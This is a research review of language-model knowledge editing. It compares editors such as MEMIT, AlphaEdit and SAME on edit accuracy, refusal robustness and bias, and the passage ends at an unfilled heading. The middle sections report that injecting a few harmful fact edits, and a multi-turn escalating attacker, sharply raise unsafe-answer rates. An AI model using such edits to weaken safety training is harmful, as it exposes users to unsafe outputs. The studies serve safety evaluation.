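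When several institutions made the 5,000 edits and a server combined their updates, edit success was 79.7%, compared with 97.1% when all the edits were made in one place. The score on neighboring facts fell from 64.4% to 60.2%. Both losses grew with the number of institutions. Sugawara and Okada derived weights that match AlphaEdit's formula, and these restored the neighbor score and most of the edit success. The facts were the same in each case, so the loss came from the way the server combined the updates.

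### A sequential rule that matches one batch

Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about edits that arrive one after another. MEMIT's batch formula minimizes a total error over the new facts and the sampled knowledge, and it depends on the edits only through two sums. Both sums can grow as facts arrive:

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + kₜkₜᵀ and Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁ + rₜkₜᵀ.

Here, kₜ is the key of edit t, and rₜ is the gap between its target output, vₜ, and the output of the original matrix W₀. A starts as C₀, MEMIT's term for ordinary text, and B starts at zero. After each edit, the new matrix is

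Wₜ = W₀ + BₜAₜ⁻¹.

This is exactly the batch solution for the first t facts. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the order of the edits no longer matters. The same result follows from updating the latest weights:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + (vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹.

The batch-equivalent rule is a form of recursive least squares, a standard way to refit a model as data comes in. Sequential MEMIT differs from it in two ways. First, its inverse leaves out the keys of earlier edits, so a new edit can change the outputs for those keys. Second, it starts from the edited model's current output, while the batch-equivalent rule aims at a target computed on the original model, so each step of that rule also undoes what earlier edits did to the new key's output.

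Liu and colleagues derive matching rules for AlphaEdit and for EMMET, a batch version of ROME. The developer has to keep the original matrix and A. For Llama-3-8B, this takes about 0.2 gigabytes more per edited layer than other editing methods need, regardless of the number of edits.

#### Results at 10,000 edits

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 10,000 edits from CounterFact and 10,000 from ZsRE, editing one fact at a time. They also compared their rule with other sequential editors. The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 6,000 edits. SimIE and HSE are other editors that take earlier edits into account.

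| | CounterFact, edit success | CounterFact, paraphrases | ZsRE, edit success | ZsRE, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SimIE | 0 | 0 | 74.8 | 61.3 |
| HSE | 64.6 | 42.5 | 97.8 | 93.3 |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT | 96.4 | 69.7 | 97.7 | 94.7 |

On CounterFact, the batch-equivalent rule does far better than HSE, but on ZsRE, HSE does about as well, so exact equivalence isn't always necessary. Exact equivalence mattered more on the smaller, older models, where HSE fell behind on both datasets. Fine-tuning, also included in the comparison, scored zero after only 300 edits. That is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, since Jeong and colleagues' better-tuned versions wrote nearly all of 3,000 facts.

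The equivalence is exact in algebra, but on a computer, rounding errors alone can lower edit success by ten percentage points over a long sequence of edits. On Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues compared three ways of computing the same rule over 10,000 CounterFact edits. Recomputing the matrix from the two sums after each edit gave 91.3% edit success, the same as a real batch edit. Updating the latest weights gave 88.2%. A faster version, which also updates the inverse step by step, gave 81.2%.

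The fast version made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in nine hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT and 28 for PRUNE. A developer who wants exact equivalence has to give up some of that speed.

The proof covers edits to a single layer, or to several layers that each have their own targets, as in the main experiments. It doesn't cover MEMIT's usual scheme, in which changes to lower layers alter the keys in the layers above. Liu and colleagues also tested that scheme on Qwen3-8B, and losing exact equivalence between sequential and batch editing made little practical difference. A batch edit reached 92.1% success on CounterFact, while the sequential rule reached 89.7% with targets computed on the original model and 93.8% with targets computed on the current one.

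#### How much damage comes from the procedure?

With the batch-equivalent rule, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still worked after 10,000 CounterFact edits. Sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit each broke it after about 2,000 edits from the same dataset, made to the same layers. Much of the damage in long editing sequences therefore seems to come from the order-dependent procedure rather than the number of facts.

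The number of facts still has some effect. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits on Qwen3-8B, edit success fell by 7.5 points and success on paraphrases by 5.4. A batch edit has the same losses, so changing the order of the edits can't remove them. The likely reason is that some keys overlap but have different targets, and one matrix can't fit all of them exactly.

The sequential rule needs the original weights and a record of all earlier keys, so it can't repair a model that someone has already edited in another way. It also minimizes the same error as MEMIT, so it has any side effect that one large batch would have.

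#### What the tests measured besides edit success

Liu and colleagues also tracked the size of the weights, their distance from the original weights, and how much the edited layers' outputs changed for sampled knowledge. Of the rules they compared, batch-equivalent MEMIT kept the weights closest to the originals and changed the outputs least. They also tested the models' abilities with four short tests. Between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits, Qwen3-8B lost no more than two points on sentiment classification and MMLU. The table shows its percentage accuracy on the other two tests.

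| Test | 1,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 71.5 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (NLI) | 83.5 | 83.0 | 80.5 |

These figures rule out a collapse, but they are too imprecise to show small losses. Every score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per test. With so few questions, chance can easily move a score by three points. The two-point fall on MMLU may therefore be due to chance, and a real loss of that size could go unnoticed.

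The very low locality scores are less alarming than they look. By Liu and colleagues' stated definition, an unchanged model should score 100%. But SERAC, which leaves the original weights alone and failed to apply a single edit in this test, scored 21.6% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The test apparently counts how often the model's top answer is the dataset's correct one, and an unedited model would score about 22%. After 10,000 edits, the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8% on the same model. On GPT-J, it scored 11.9%, compared with 12.5% for SERAC.

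Therefore, little of the correct knowledge in this sample disappeared. But the unedited Llama model would have failed nearly four fifths of the questions, and editing could have changed its answers to those without affecting the score. Qwen3-8B has no comparable baseline, but its locality score fell by 2.5 points between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, so it did lose some correct answers.

All these tests score short answers, so they don't show whether an edited model still writes well. Suresh and Hariharan's AlphaEdit models no longer wrote well, despite good scores. Liu and colleagues also did not test refusals, bias or truthfulness, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a chat model with safety training.

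## Do harmless fact edits weaken refusals and other safety behavior?

In the best available test, 1,000 harmless edits barely changed how often chat models gave unsafe answers. Making 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit raised the unsafe-answer rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 12.3% to 21.0%, while making the same number with MEMIT raised it by one percentage point. The experiment had no control to show whether AlphaEdit weakened the model's refusals specifically or damaged the model generally.

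### An early warning that didn't test refusals

In 2024, Li and colleagues concluded that a few dozen edits compromise a model's safety, even if the model has had safety training. They tested their edited models on TruthfulQA (817 multiple-choice questions) and ToxiGen (940 statements to classify as toxic or harmless). The table gives the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B's scores on both tests and on MMLU, in percent.

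| Edits | ROME, TruthfulQA | ROME, ToxiGen | ROME, MMLU | MEMIT, TruthfulQA | MEMIT, ToxiGen | MEMIT, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 53.5 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 53.5 |
| 10 | 38.9 | 47.4 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 48.5 | 53.6 |
| 20 | 38.7 | 47.4 | 53.1 | 39.2 | 49.1 | 53.6 |
| 50 | 26.4 | 45.0 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 47.7 | 53.3 |
| 100 | 28.3 | 52.5 | 18.8 | 23.5 | 58.4 | 0 |

Scores hardly changed through 20 edits. After 50 ROME edits, the model had lost 13 points on TruthfulQA and 12 on MMLU. With MEMIT, the large drop on TruthfulQA came at 100 edits, when the model could no longer answer any MMLU question. These scores are evidence that a model does worse on TruthfulQA once editing has broken it, not that editing makes a working model less safe.

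Several scores rose at 100 edits. The MEMIT model scored 58.4 on ToxiGen, the highest in the comparison, but zero on MMLU. Li and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from severe disruption of the model's knowledge, and their figures support this. Many of the broken models scored exactly 43.3 or 56.7 on ToxiGen. These two scores add up to 100, as expected if some models labeled every statement toxic and others labeled every statement harmless.

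ToxiGen was a poor test for these models because even the unedited ones scored between 42% and 52%, about as well as guessing. One set of safety scores for the base version of Llama-2 is also probably a copying error. The PMET and ROME scores on both safety tests are almost identical from 5 to 100 edits, even though by 100 edits the model's MMLU score had collapsed with ROME and was unchanged with PMET.

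The larger problem is that neither test measures refusals.

### Refusals after thousands of harmless edits

In *SAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked edited chat models harmful questions and used a trained classifier to decide whether each answer was unsafe. They don't state the number of questions, but their percentages fit a set of 700. In some experiments, they also used GPT-5 to score how harmful the answers were. They compared MEMIT, AlphaEdit, NSE (which updates selected neurons) and their own method, SAME, which is designed to protect refusals during editing.

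Before editing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 12.3% of the questions unsafely. The table gives the rate after sequential edits from CounterFact, in percent.

| Harmless edits | NSE | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| 1,500 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 16.7 | 12.3 |
| 2,000 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 21.0 | 12.6 |
| 2,500 | 16.4 | 14.9 | 17.9 | 12.6 |

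At 1,000 edits, the largest increase is 1.7 points, or about 12 more unsafe answers out of 700. GPT-5's harm score was 1.68 before editing and between 1.65 and 1.68 after 1,000 edits with NSE, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Using false facts, as CounterFact does, seems to matter little for refusals, because 1,000 edits from ZsRE gave similar rates of 13.0% to 14.4%.

Differences of one or two percentage points mean little here. Wang and colleagues state in the paper's *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026) that the results come from a single run. One of their tables also gives a rate of 9.1% and another gives 7.4% for what appears to be the same condition, 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-4B-Instruct with NSE.

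AlphaEdit's result at 2,000 edits is too large to dismiss this way. The edited model gave about 61 more unsafe answers than it did before editing, and its rate of unsafe answers had risen steadily from 500 edits on. The content of the edits is an unlikely cause, because MEMIT and NSE wrote facts from the same dataset and left the rate near 13%. The difference must come mainly from how AlphaEdit changes the weights.

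One possible explanation is that AlphaEdit's projection shifts side effects onto harmful requests, which its Wikipedia sample doesn't cover. Another is that AlphaEdit damaged the model more than MEMIT did. By 2,000 edits, its success on paraphrases had fallen to 86.9%, while MEMIT's was still 93.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unsafe-answer rate then fell to 17.9% at 2,500 edits because the model's general ability declined. They report no MMLU scores beyond 1,000 edits, so this is a guess.

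A developer could not have relied on locality scores to detect the increase in unsafe answers. After 500 AlphaEdit edits, the locality score was already down to 66.1%, but the unsafe-answer rate was the same as before editing. After 2,500 MEMIT edits, the locality score was better, at 74.3%, but the unsafe-answer rate was higher.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct started at 9.7% and generally changed later.

| Harmless edits | NSE | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SAME |
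|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| 1,500 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 2,000 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 14.0 | 9.1 |
| 2,500 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 12.6 | 7.9 |
| 3,000 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 15.6 | 6.7 |
| 3,500 | 17.4 | 10.7 | collapse | 5.8 |

With MEMIT, the rate stayed within 1.4 points of its starting value. Wang and colleagues describe an upward trend for all the existing editors, which fits NSE and AlphaEdit but not MEMIT on this model.

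AlphaEdit had already damaged Qwen3 by the time unsafe answers became more common. After 1,000 harmless edits, the model scored 47% on MMLU with AlphaEdit, compared with 61% with NSE and 64% with MEMIT. The model edited with AlphaEdit collapsed at 3,500 edits, and Wang and colleagues give no unsafe-answer rate for that point. Edit success was still 86.5%, the same as at 3,000 edits, so it did not reflect the collapse.

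They also edited a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with 1,000 harmless facts. The rates were between 11.7% and 13.0% with the three existing editors. They report no figure for the unedited model, but the narrow range suggests that none of the three had a large effect.

### A few harmful edits matter more than a thousand harmless ones

In a second set of experiments, Wang and colleagues kept the total at 1,000 edits but replaced some of the facts with harmful content. The remaining edits came from CounterFact. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers that were unsafe.

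| Share of harmful edits | NSE | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| 5% | 28.7 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 21.1 |
| 10% | 37.1 | 32.6 | 39.1 | 23.4 |
| 20% | 37.4 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 31.7 |
| 50% | 54.7 | 55.4 | 61.1 | 43.7 |

The rate mostly rises with the share. Even at 5%, it is at least twice as high as with harmless edits for all three existing editors. Qwen3 is more resistant at that share, with rates of 10.9% for MEMIT and 23.6% to 25.7% for the other two editors.

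This comparison separates the effect of the edits' content from general damage better than anything else in the paper. The editor and the number of edits are the same in every row. Llama's MMLU score is also about the same, at 57% with all three editors when every edit is harmless and 54% to 59% when 5% are harmful. General damage therefore can't explain an increase of 13 to 31 points. The separation isn't complete, because the harmful edits may have needed larger weight changes, but the content of the edits is by far the most likely cause.

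In the same comparison, one thousand harmless edits changed Llama's rate by less than two points, so the number of edits alone has little effect at that scale. A developer who updates a model with facts from an outside source would have more reason to worry about a few bad entries than about the many harmless ones.

### Why the rate can fall as a model breaks

A classifier that looks for harmful content will probably count an empty string or random characters as safe, because an answer has to be coherent enough to be harmful. The unsafe-answer rate therefore depends on both how often the model still writes coherently and how often its coherent answers comply with harmful requests.

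Suppose half of an edited model's answers to harmful questions are garbled, and a quarter of the coherent ones comply. Its unsafe-answer rate would be 12.5%, almost the same as for the unedited Llama-3. Judged by this rate alone, the edits would seem to have left refusals intact, even though a coherent answer had become twice as likely to comply.

Something similar happened when Qwen3 was edited with AlphaEdit. As the share of harmful edits rose from 20% to 50%, the unsafe-answer rate fell from 53.6% to 31.0%, but the harm score assigned by GPT-5 hardly changed, going from 3.41 to 3.36. Only the first measure suggests that the model became much safer. MMLU also fell, from 41% to 35%, and Wang and colleagues report that the damaged model tended to give vague answers that counted as safe.

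Human checks support the harm score but leave it unclear which measure to trust. Three annotators scored the answers that edited versions of Qwen3 gave to 100 harmful questions, and their average scores were broadly similar to GPT-5's. This doesn't validate the separate classifier behind the unsafe-answer rate, which is the only safety measure Wang and colleagues report for more than 1,000 harmless edits.

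One remedy is to measure garbled output separately. *AnchorRep* (2026), which concerns defenses that alter a model's internal representations, proposes a "benign garble rate", the share of 1,320 harmless prompts that the model answers with gibberish. A trained detector and a few simple rules identify the gibberish, for example by checking whether one token makes up more than a quarter of the text. A drop in the unsafe-answer rate does not show that a model is safer if its garble rate rises at the same time.

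Excessive refusal can also lower the rate. XSTest, one of the benchmarks that Suresh and Hariharan added to their study of AlphaEdit, can detect this because it mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound alarming and checks whether the model refuses only the unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues have no such test, so a low rate in their tables could come from a model that refuses only unsafe prompts or from one that refuses harmless prompts too.

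### Random noise weakens refusals too

Damage unrelated to facts can also raise the rate. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, added random noise to all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model Wang and colleagues edited. They also tried adding noise to the hidden states instead, and rounding the weights to 4 bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run.

They scored answers to harmful questions from the HarmBench test set in three ways: with two trained classifiers (HarmBench's own and Llama Guard 3) and by checking whether the answer opened with a refusal phrase. The table gives the resulting unsafe-answer rates, in percent, and the average score on 11 ability tests.

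| Change to the model | Ability tests | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| Weak weight noise | 64.9 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 16.3 |
| Medium weight noise | 62.3 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.7 |
| Strong weight noise | 59.9 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 65.3 | 21.0 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| Strongest hidden-state noise | 51.8 | 23.3 | 62.7 | 56.0 |

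Strong weight noise raised the rate by 6 to 15 points, depending on the measure. AlphaEdit's increase of 8.7 points at 2,000 edits falls within that range, so general damage could account for all of it. But the experiments used different questions and classifiers, and the noise altered every weight, while the editors changed only five layers.

Rounding the weights, which developers do routinely, roughly doubled the rate on both classifiers and lowered scores on the ability tests by only 2.5 points. The increase of 2.6 points after 2,500 MEMIT edits looks small by comparison, even allowing for the different tests.

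The last row shows how unreliable these measures become when a model is damaged. HarmBench's classifier rated 23.3% of the answers unsafe, while Llama Guard rated 62.7% of the same answers unsafe. The check for refusal phrases counts gibberish as compliance because it doesn't open with an apology.

A matched random perturbation would show how much of an editor's effect is general damage. The researcher adds random noise to the original version of each matrix that the editor changed, matching the total size of the edit to that matrix, then runs the same tests on the noisy model as on the edited one. If both give 21% unsafe answers, the edits did nothing specific to refusals. If the noisy model stays at 12%, the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

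However, random noise may do less harm than an edit of the same size, because noise spreads over thousands of directions in a matrix while an edit concentrates its change in a few. The two models should therefore also have similar MMLU scores. Anand made this kind of comparison to study how edited models weigh evidence, but Wang and colleagues did not make one in their study of refusals. Their data can show that AlphaEdit made Llama-3 less safe at 2,000 edits, but can't distinguish a specific effect on refusals from the effect of noise.

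### How SAME protects refusals

SAME starts from AlphaEdit and adds a safety direction and a wider projection. To find the direction, Wang and colleagues run the unedited model twice on each of 3,000 harmful questions, once with an instruction that leads it to refuse and once with an instruction that leads it to comply. They record the hidden state at the last edited layer both times. Then they fit a linear map, T, that turns the complying state into the refusing one. For any hidden state *h*, the safety direction is

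d = (T(*h*) − *h*) / ‖T(*h*) − *h*‖,

a vector of length 1 that points from *h* toward the corresponding refusing state.

The map explains over 99.9% of the variation in held-out pairs. However, a map that changed nothing might also score well, because both states in a pair come from the same question and may be very similar to begin with. The printed formula for T has the complying and refusing states swapped, which would reverse the direction. This is probably a misprint, because the method does lower the unsafe-answer rate.

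SAME uses the direction in both steps of an edit. When gradient descent searches for the change to the hidden state, Δ*h*, that produces the new answer, *o*\*, it now maximizes

log P(*o*\*) + α⟨Δ*h*, d⟩.

The second term rewards changes that point toward refusal, and α sets its weight (0.05 for Llama-3). The weight update in the last edited layer then becomes

Δ = (R + γd) KᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹.

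This is AlphaEdit's formula with γd added to R, the gap between desired and current outputs, and the stabilizing term set to I. Each edit therefore inserts its fact and also shifts the model slightly toward refusal.

SAME also extends the projection, P, to cover keys from harmful questions that the unedited model answers safely, in addition to the keys from ordinary text. It allows updates only in directions that neither group uses much, which addresses the gap in AlphaEdit's guarantee.

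Wang and colleagues removed the safety direction from one or both steps to see which parts matter. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers after 1,000 CounterFact edits, 20% of them harmful.

| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 54.1 | 53.6 |
| SAME without the safety direction | 42.0 | 13.3 |
| SAME, direction only in the search for the new value | 43.7 | 12.0 |
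| SAME, direction only in the weight update | 39.4 | 12.7 |
| Full SAME | 31.7 | 10.6 |

On Qwen3, most of the improvement over AlphaEdit appears even without the safety direction. The wider projection is the obvious explanation, which would fit the idea that AlphaEdit weakens refusals because its sample leaves out harmful requests. But the version without the direction also had a much better locality score than AlphaEdit (77.2% versus 63.1%), so it may just have damaged the model less overall. On Llama-3, the projection and the direction seem to contribute about equally, and the direction helps much more when both steps use it.

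SAME kept Llama-3's rate between 12.0% and 12.6% through 2,500 harmless edits. It protects less well against harmful ones. After 100 purely harmful edits, Qwen3's rate rose only slightly, from 9.7% to 10.6%, but Llama-3's more than doubled, from 12.3% to 25.7%. Wang and colleagues describe both results as very close to those of the unedited models, but this is true only of Qwen3. The other editors that didn't collapse did worse on Llama-3, with rates between 33.3% and 56.7%.

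SAME also did well when another language model played an attacker who escalated its requests over up to ten turns. When 20% of the edits were harmful, the attacker succeeded in 2 of 82 conversations with SAME, compared with 17 for MEMIT, 17 for NSE and 51 for AlphaEdit. There is no result for an unedited model or for one with only harmless edits.

SAME needs only modest extra computation. For Qwen3, preparing the direction and the projection takes about 39 minutes once, and 100 edits then take 421 seconds, compared with 419 for AlphaEdit. The loss in editing quality is clearer. On Llama-3, when 20% of the edits were harmful, giving the safety direction more weight (α) in the search for the new value reduced success on paraphrases from 93.6% at α = 0 to 89.8% at α = 0.05 and 86.5% at α = 0.10. After 2,500 harmless edits on Llama-3, SAME protected refusals better than MEMIT but disturbed more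 neighboring facts, with a locality score of 66.8% compared with MEMIT's 74.3%.

SAME may also make models too cautious. Qwen3's unsafe-answer rate fell from 9.7% to 5.8% after 3,500 harmless edits. Every edit includes a push toward refusal, and overlap between keys could spread these pushes to other questions, where they would add up. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steer2Edit* that strongly steering a model's hidden states along a fixed direction often makes it less useful. The drop is welcome if Qwen3 became better at recognizing harm, but if it also started refusing harmless questions, SAME replaced one side effect with another, and its edits were by definition not value-neutral. A test such as XSTest could check whether Qwen3 refuses more harmless questions after the edits.

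Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAME may not stop false facts that look harmless. The safety direction separates hidden states that lead to refusal from those that lead to compliance, and a wrong statement about a medicine can resemble any other fact. SAME may therefore write it into the model like a legitimate update, and the edited model could repeat the error as medical advice in response to a harmless request that it has no reason to refuse.

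## Can editing an ordinary fact make a model more biased?

Editing an ordinary fact about a person can make a model lose other facts about that person and, with some editing methods, about other people too. Edits to a person's gender or citizenship can also make the model write more sexist or xenophobic text. Nearly all the evidence comes from one study, whose data can't show whether editing gave the model a new prejudice or damaged its knowledge and exposed prejudices it already had.

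### How Seesaw-CF tests for bias

Standard locality scores weight every unintended change equally, so a model could keep a good average even if most of the facts it lost were about people from one part of the world. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) extended CounterFact into a dataset called Seesaw-CF to break these changes down by group. Each of its 3,516 cases changes one attribute of a real person: field of work, native language, birthplace, citizenship or gender. The researchers edited GPT-J with constrained fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT, and edited the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with MEMIT.

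One test concerns other people. Suppose an edit changes the native language of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English. The test then asks for the mother tongue of people who really are native English speakers, such as Barack Obama. The score is

D = [P(English) − P(Dutch)] after the edit − [P(English) − P(Dutch)] before it.

A negative score means the model has become less confident in the right answer. For each new value, Halevy and colleagues took up to 100 men and 100 women from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They used its "ethnic group" labels to assign each person's race and region of origin.

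Another test checks a second attribute of the edited person, such as field of work after an edit to gender. Finally, the model writes up to 100 tokens about the person, and raters compare the texts from before and after the edit.

### Confidence in facts about other people

The table shows the average change in GPT-J's confidence by the race of the person asked about. A dash means the test included no such people.

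| Edited attribute, editor | White | Black | Latine | Jewish | East Asian | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship, fine-tuning | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Citizenship, MEND | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.09 | 0.03 | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Citizenship, MEMIT | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Birthplace, fine-tuning | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.03 | – |
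| Birthplace, MEND | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.01 | – |
| Birthplace, MEMIT | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.13 | – |
| Language, fine-tuning | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Language, MEND | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Language, MEMIT | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Halevy and colleagues conclude that editing makes models less confident in facts about Asian, Black, Latine and African people, especially with fine-tuning and MEND. The clearest support is the result for citizenship with MEND, where confidence fell by 0.28 for people from East Asia and 0.20 for people from Africa, but by only 0.02 for people from North America and 0.03 for people from Western Europe.

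Birthplace shows nearly the opposite pattern. With MEND, confidence fell by 0.15 for people from North America and 0.14 for those from Western Europe, compared with 0.09 for Africa and 0.06 for East Asia. Fine-tuning gave a similar ranking. After language edits with MEMIT, the region with the largest drop was Western Europe, at 0.08. So the groups lose confidence unequally, but which group loses most depends on the attribute and the editor.

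The results for men and women were almost the same. Where confidence fell, the gap between them was at most 0.013. Edits to field of work barely changed any group's scores.

The results for Asia and Africa also depend on few places. Seesaw-CF's citizenship values include 77 from Europe but only six from Asia and two from Africa, and only one of its 232 birthplaces is in Africa. Because the people tested must share the edit's new value, a group's score partly reflects which countries the edits used. When MEND changed someone's citizenship to a North American country, the model stayed confident about citizens of that country whatever their race, which suggests that country mattered more than race.

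#### Why a higher score isn't always good

CounterFact tests an edit on neighbors, which are other subjects that share the old answer, and counts it as an error if the edit spreads to them. Seesaw-CF instead tests people who share the new answer, so the same kind of spread raises their scores. For example, if an edit from male to female made the model call everyone a woman, the score would go up for every woman in the test.

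Something like this may have happened with MEND. After gender edits, confidence rose by 0.89 to 0.98 in every racial group, a suspiciously large gain given that the edits were not meant to improve this knowledge. MEMIT's gains on birthplace could have the same cause. A fall in the score is harder to explain this way, because the edit pushes the model toward the correct answer for these people. It more likely reflects a broader disturbance of the model.

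#### Newer models

After edits with MEMIT, Halevy and colleagues counted nine declines in confidence for GPT-J and 22 for the chat version of Mistral, but the newer model's changes were tiny. Across the two Llama 2 and two Mistral models, no statistically significant decline by race, region or gender exceeded 0.014. After citizenship edits, for example, confidence about people from Africa fell by 0.010 in the base version of Mistral, and confidence about East Asian people rose by 0.021 in the chat version of Llama 2.

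A user would probably not notice changes of this size. They are often at least ten times smaller than GPT-J's, so part of the difference may come from how the scores were calculated for each model. Fine-tuning and MEND, the editors that lowered confidence most on GPT-J, have no results on the newer models.

### Losing a physicist's field of work

One edit changes the gender of Lee Alvin DuBridge, an American physicist, from male to female. The model then has to complete "Lee Alvin DuBridge's field of work is", and the correct answer doesn't depend on gender. The model passes only if it gives the true field the highest probability from a list of 219 fields.

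Across all the gender edits, GPT-J got the field of work right for 23.7% of people before editing and 1.8% after editing with MEND. The table gives accuracy in percent for this and three other combinations.

| Edited attribute → attribute checked | Before | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender → field of work | 23.7 | 16.5 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Birthplace → field of work | 21.8 | 18.9 | 14.9 | 12.3 |
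| Citizenship → field of work | 18.1 | 19.6 | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| Field of work → citizenship | 27.9 | 26.8 | 11.2 | 20.1 |

MEND did worst in three of the four cases, and MEMIT did worst in the fourth. When Halevy and colleagues edited something other than gender and then checked gender, accuracy stayed above 98% with every editor, but the gender question has only two possible answers.

Prejudice isn't needed to explain these large losses. Takahashi and colleagues found the same kind of loss in an artificial world whose entities have no gender, race or nationality. In their small models, a ROME edit shifted the edited layer's output between 1.2 and 5 times as strongly for other facts about the subject as for facts about other subjects with the same relation. MEMIT also writes its change at the subject's name, so some damage to DuBridge's other facts is expected. MEND works differently, but Halevy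 and colleagues noticed that it often made GPT-J's longer texts incoherent, which suggests general damage.

Gender edits reduced accuracy on field of work more than edits to birthplace or citizenship did. A stereotype might contribute, if the model assigns a lower probability to a woman being a physicist. Or the edit might just need a larger change to the weights, because GPT-J was already almost always right about gender. The wrong answers would help decide between these explanations, but an accuracy score counts every wrong field the same, whether it is nursing or geology. If the model placed male physicists in nursing or the arts after they were edited to be women, but made no comparable errors for women edited to be men, that would be evidence of a stereotype.

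### What the edited model writes about people

Three annotators compared 252 pairs of texts that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. For each of seven flaws, they gave a pair 1 if the text from after the edit showed more of it, −1 if the text from before did, and 0 if there was no difference. Halevy and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 rate about 59,000 pairs, including texts from fine-tuned models. The table gives average ratings.

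| Flaw | Humans, all MEMIT edits | Humans, gender edits | Humans, citizenship edits | GPT-3.5, MEMIT | GPT-3.5, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 0.160 | 0.509 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Xenophobia | 0.057 | −0.009 | 0.172 | 0.192 | 0.059 |
| Unfounded religious content | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.081 | −0.040 | −0.039 |
| Racism | 0.019 | −0.014 | 0.059 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Classism | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.051 | −0.060 | −0.068 |
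| Unfounded conservative content | −0.007 | −0.009 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Focus on the US or UK | −0.025 | 0.000 | −0.011 | −0.092 | −0.083 |

In human ratings, the largest increase was in sexism after gender edits, where the share of "more sexist" ratings exceeded the share of "less sexist" ratings by 51 percentage points. Edits to field of work caused no significant increase in any flaw.

Some edits led to grotesque descriptions of people. After an edit to the gender of the laser physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow, GPT-J began its description with "Arthur Leonard Schawlow is a female cat". When an edit made the French mathematician Michel Chasles stateless, the model described him as a legal concept that arose after the Holocaust. It called Josias Simmler, a sixteenth-century Swiss theologian, a former guard at Auschwitz. Halevy and colleagues point out that a model may need a gender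 edit like Schawlow's to describe a transgender woman correctly, and that the result could be dehumanizing.

#### How far the raters agreed

All three annotators gave the same rating for 79% of pairs on sexism, 83% on xenophobia and 93% on racism. Agreement was lowest, at 64%, on focus on the US or UK. GPT-3.5 agreed with at least one annotator in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the flaw. This measure of agreement is lenient when the annotators disagree. It is also easy to satisfy for a rare flaw such as racism, because a rater that always answered 0 would do well.

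Humans and GPT-3.5 agreed less on the averages. Both found more sexism, xenophobia and racism after MEMIT edits, but they disagreed on the direction of change for religion and classism. For religion, GPT-3.5 was told only to check whether the text mentioned religion, whereas the annotators looked for invented or stereotyped religious content.

The average sexism score from human annotators is 32 times GPT-3.5's. Part of the gap comes from the sample, because gender edits made up 29% of the pairs that humans rated but only about 8% of Seesaw-CF's cases. With 8% gender edits, the human average would be roughly 0.055, still about eleven times GPT-3.5's. I would trust the annotators more than GPT-3.5 on sexism, although they knew which text came from the edited model and what the edit was, which may have influenced them.

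MEMIT looks worse than fine-tuning in these ratings, mainly on xenophobia. However, after fine-tuning, the edit often didn't appear in longer texts, so some of those texts may have described the person as if no edit had been made.

### Did the model become prejudiced?

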